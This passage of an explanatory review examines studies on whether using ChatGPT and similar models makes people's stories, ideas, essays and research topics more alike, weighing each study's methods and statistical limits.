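The similarity score is the cosine similarity between a story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Both increases were less than one point, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points from lowest to highest, so the increases were 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the range of about a hundred of them would be around five standard deviations, and each increase would be about half a standard deviation.

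Embeddings of whole stories reflect both wording and ideas, so the experiment can't show which of the two became more similar. The ban on copying limited how many phrases the stories shared. But readers found the stories better written when the writer had access to five ideas, and a common polished style could explain part of the increase in similarity.

Writers with access to GPT-4 produced stories about 5 per cent closer to its ideas than unaided writers did. This made the stories more like each other, probably because GPT-4's ideas were similar too. The software sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence prompt for every writer with the same topic. Writers could not add to the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stories would have converged if they could. Offering writers five ideas instead of one improved the stories' ratings without making the stories more similar.

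Writers who did worst on a test of listing ten words as different from each other as possible gained the most. Access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7 per cent, while the best performers hardly gained. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that GPT-4 lifted the best stories above what creative people write alone. A magazine that publishes only a few of its submissions might therefore see little improvement in the stories it prints, and have a slightly less varied set to choose from. Each writer still has a reason to use the model, which is why Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma.

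### Brainstorming with ChatGPT or a deck of cards

Each of those writers produced one story, so the experiment could not show whether the model also narrowed each person's own range. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, had people list as many ideas as they could in eight minutes. The tasks included making a jigsaw puzzle more engaging and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Each person did two tasks with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt. The cards give vague advice such as "Turn it upside down". These are the averages for the 33 people who followed the instructions:

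| | ChatGPT | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Categories covered | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Distance from the average of everyone's ideas | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Distance from the average of the person's own ideas | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Ideas that nobody else had | 0.74 | 0.97 |

People had more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and their ideas covered more categories. Each person's list was about as varied as with the cards, but different people's ideas were more alike. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas without making anyone fixate on a narrow set. The same pattern appears when models work alone.

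The evidence that people's ideas converged is fairly weak. The difference in distance from everyone's average only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038), and the difference in unique ideas was not significant. Two other ways of counting rare ideas also showed no significant difference, and one of them slightly favoured ChatGPT. Ideas written with ChatGPT were also longer, averaging 8.3 words compared with 6.5 after common filler words were removed, and length can affect embeddings. The two distances are also hard to compare, because it would be strange for people's ideas to be so much further from their own average than from everyone's.

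The experiment also had no condition in which people worked without a tool. The groups may therefore have differed because the cards made people's ideas more varied than usual, rather than because ChatGPT made them less varied.

Of the 36 people recruited, 31 pasted the task straight into ChatGPT, so most of them sent it the same request. Only one copied a whole answer without choosing or editing. About two-thirds wrote down some ideas of their own before turning to ChatGPT, but their ideas were no less similar to other people's than those of people who started with ChatGPT. With so few participants, the comparison could easily have missed a benefit from writing down ideas first.

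People can notice repetition in their own list of ideas, but not its overlap with what ChatGPT has told everyone else. Anderson and colleagues suggest that software could warn users when a suggestion resembles what other users have already received, but they did not test this.

In an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), people wrote short argumentative essays with help from either GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version post-trained to follow instructions. Their essays became more alike in wording and content only when they used InstructGPT. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output, and suggests that some of the narrowing carries over to what people write with the model.

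### The average over 19 studies

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that, on average, people who used AI produced work more similar to other people's. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average difference as 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a piece of work made with AI would be more typical of its group than one made without it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small and found that publication bias did not explain it.

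Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest for idea generation, which included problems such as how to improve public transport. The researchers found no strong evidence of a difference among the other three types of task, which were open-ended creativity tests, writing and visual art. Dolan suggests that people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when they have a defined problem to solve. If so, the average across all tasks may understate the effect on tasks such as designing products for students.

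The average also combines studies that measured diversity using embeddings and studies that had experts judge how varied the work was. De Rooij and Biskjaer define the outcome as diversity of meaning, so their result is mainly about ideas.

In a few of the studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. Dolan notes that this result comes from a small group of studies and is tentative. If it holds up, a company could not restore the variety of its employees' ideas just by asking them to work without AI for an afternoon.

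De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a subtle effect becomes important when very many people use similar systems. How important it becomes depends on how many people still work without them. If half a class uses a model, the other half's ideas remain in the pool, so the class loses less variety than a comparison between the two halves would suggest. Experiments that compare entirely assisted groups with unaided ones show what would happen if everyone used AI.

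### Writing before and after ChatGPT

Experiments last about an hour and use artificial tasks, so researchers have also compared texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to see whether ordinary writing has changed.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues (not the team that built sets of personas) studied personal statements by 372,793 applicants to American universities. Another version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, says there were four universities. After ChatGPT's release, the essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay became more similar in meaning, and so did essays by different applicants. Wording and ideas also moved in opposite directions in the stories of the Olmo 3 reasoning model.

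Raters judged the later essays more creative, which the researchers attribute to more varied vocabulary. The varied vocabulary outweighed the loss of variety in ideas even when raters considered many essays together. An admissions officer might therefore not notice that applicants' ideas were converging.

The timing alone does not show that ChatGPT caused the change, because there was no comparable group of applicants without access to it. The changes were strongest among applicants from minority groups, and the US Supreme Court's decision to end race-conscious admissions in June 2023 may have affected what those applicants chose to write about. But AI use had the same effects in three controlled experiments the team ran, some of whose participants were applicants from the main study. AI therefore probably caused some of the trend, but it is unclear how much.

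A study by Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* seems to have found the reverse, that style became more uniform while meaning hardly changed. The researchers analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT was released, then declined further as people used language models more.

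In a separate part of the study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of texts written by people. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting reduced the variation in the texts' complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. In 87 per cent of cases, the similarity in meaning between the original and the rewritten text was above 0.95.

This is consistent with the results for admissions essays. Texts can become more alike in complexity while each uses more varied words, for example if weaker writers' vocabulary catches up with that of stronger ones. A model that rewrites a finished text starts with the writer's ideas, so the meaning probably survives. A model has far more influence over the ideas when someone asks it what to write about. A similarity of 0.95 is also compatible with a slight shift towards the average. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, similarity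 increased by less than 0.01 on the same scale, although the embedding models may have differed.

The long-term trend has the same weakness as any comparison over time. The mix of people who post on Reddit or publish articles may have changed, and some of the later texts may be entirely machine-written. Either could make a collection more uniform even if existing writers kept the same style.

### Which topics scientists study

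In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied research topics using 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a classifier to find the papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

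To measure the range of topics, the team computed embeddings of titles and abstracts, drew samples of papers and calculated

knowledge extent = max |pᵢ − c|

where pᵢ is the embedding of paper i and c is the average embedding of the sample. This is the distance from the centre to the most unusual paper. The median was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six sciences. One outlying paper can determine the score of a whole sample, but a measure of how evenly the papers were spread also showed AI papers to be more concentrated.

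Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cover a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than papers that do not. They write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. One would expect papers that share a method to cover a narrower range, partly because abstracts that mention neural networks have similar embeddings. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so AI could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by 4.63 per cent.

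Selection is another problem, since researchers choose whether to use AI and what to use it on. The team found that AI was most common in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding mattered little. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their sample was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and their results for the generative AI period are preliminary. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when scientists ask a language model for research ideas.

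AI can also draw researchers towards neglected topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins. After its predictions became available, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins whose structures were already known. This fits the explanation based on data, because AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none. Hill and Stein have so far found no similar shift in early-stage drug development.
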